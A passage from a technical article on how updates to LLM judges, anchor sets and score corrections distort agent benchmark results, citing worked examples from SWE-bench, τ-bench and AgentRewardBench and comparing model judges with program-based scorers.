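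Suppose two agents each solve half the issues, and the judge accepts 90% of correct patches from both. If the judge also accepts 40% of the old agent's incorrect patches and 60% of the new one's, their judged scores are 65% and 75%. The new agent appears to gain 10 points, although neither the judge nor the true success rate has changed. Frozen anchors can't reveal this error. Something similar happened with an update to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its success rate on the tests fell by 0.4 points, but its scores from GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol as judges rose by 8.0 and 9.6 points.

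Correcting the new score with the judge's error rates on the old agent can increase the error. The usual correction subtracts the false acceptance rate from the score and divides by the difference between the true and false acceptance rates. Here that gives (0.75 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 70%, which turns a 10-point error into a 20-point one. Across Jiapeng Li's comparisons, this correction raised the average error from 3.8 points to 19.5. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case with biology questions in which using the same error rates for two models ranked the better one lower with high confidence.

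### Anchors that no longer resemble the answers

A judge can also change how it scores only some kinds of answers. If it starts scoring code 0.2 lower and code makes up a tenth of the anchors, the average falls by only 0.02. Detecting the more lenient Gemini judge with 200 anchors took about 500 outputs, even though it moved average scores by up to 0.07. Separate anchors for each topic would reveal such a change sooner, but each topic needs enough of them.

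Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, show how much the choice of anchors matters. They had older and newer judges score the same research proposals. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on 48 anchors, but on a wider set the gap was only 0.11, which could be chance. Gemma 4 was much stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so a team using only weak anchors would have concluded that the new judge was strict, just as its improving system began to benefit from the judge's leniency. Anchors can also understate how much stricter a new judge is. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and by 0.73 on the wider set.

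Maintainers therefore need to add recent answers, including very good ones, to the anchors and have people rate them. They need to do this even if the judge never changes. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) reports that most judges fine-tuned on today's answers have trouble with answers from later models. Before retiring any anchors, maintainers should score the old and new ones with the same judge, so that a change of anchors doesn't look like a change of judge.

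A change in the average also doesn't show what went wrong. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed when it replaced version 3.1. The average score it gave also rose, but subtracting a constant wouldn't restore the lost distinctions. Zhang and Yang recommend checking first whether the new judge still separates good work from bad. If it doesn't, they would not use it. They would then check whether it has changed the ranking and, if so, re-score everything or keep the old judge. They would correct the average only if the judge passes both checks. They chose their thresholds after seeing much of the data, so the exact values need further testing.

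Even a suitable correction leaves errors in individual scores. With 100 human-rated essays, Sunkavalli could remove almost all of the false 133-point decline. But across all the judges, correcting the average reduced the typical error for a single essay only from 191 points to 160. An offset measured on one set of essays also didn't reliably correct the scores on another.

### When the system and the judge both change

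If both alarms go off within the window, or if the anchor alarm went off long before the main one, the method returns "judge" by design, because a changed judge makes the main alarm unreliable. This verdict doesn't rule out a decline in the product, so a team that stops investigating at that point could miss one.

The next step is to score saved outputs from before and after the change with one version of the judge, as in the table of March and June answers. Either version works if it is accurate enough on both sets, but the old version may no longer be available. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study. A judge with downloadable weights is therefore safer, as with re-run policies.

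Even a fixed judge may favour one version, so people should also check some current outputs. Jiapeng Li recommends having them label both versions' results on the same tasks. In simulated checks of 80 SWE-bench tasks, combining these labels with the judge's verdicts made the margin of error only 5% narrower than using the labels alone, so for a close comparison, nearly all the precision comes from the human labels.

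### Programs as scorers

Scoring answers with a program avoids silent updates. Like the Lean checker in the earlier proof-writing study, a test suite returns the same result for the same answer if its version and environment stay fixed and it doesn't depend on timing or chance. Maintainers can also run a new version of the tests on every saved answer at little cost. Where a program can check the result, it is probably the better scorer for an anchor layer.

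A scoring program can still measure the wrong thing, like the tests in SWE-bench Verified that rejected correct solutions. On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the program checks the final state of a database. Jiapeng Li found that one model judge reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised one agent's habit in handling requests, a habit the database check did not measure. Which scorer was right depends on whether the benchmark is meant to measure the outcome or the way the agent reached it.

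A fixed program may not treat all agents alike either. On AgentRewardBench, where experts labelled the work of web-browsing agents, the rule-based checker ranked two agents in the opposite order from the experts, whose labels put them nine points apart. When two experts labelled the same run, they agreed only 89% of the time.
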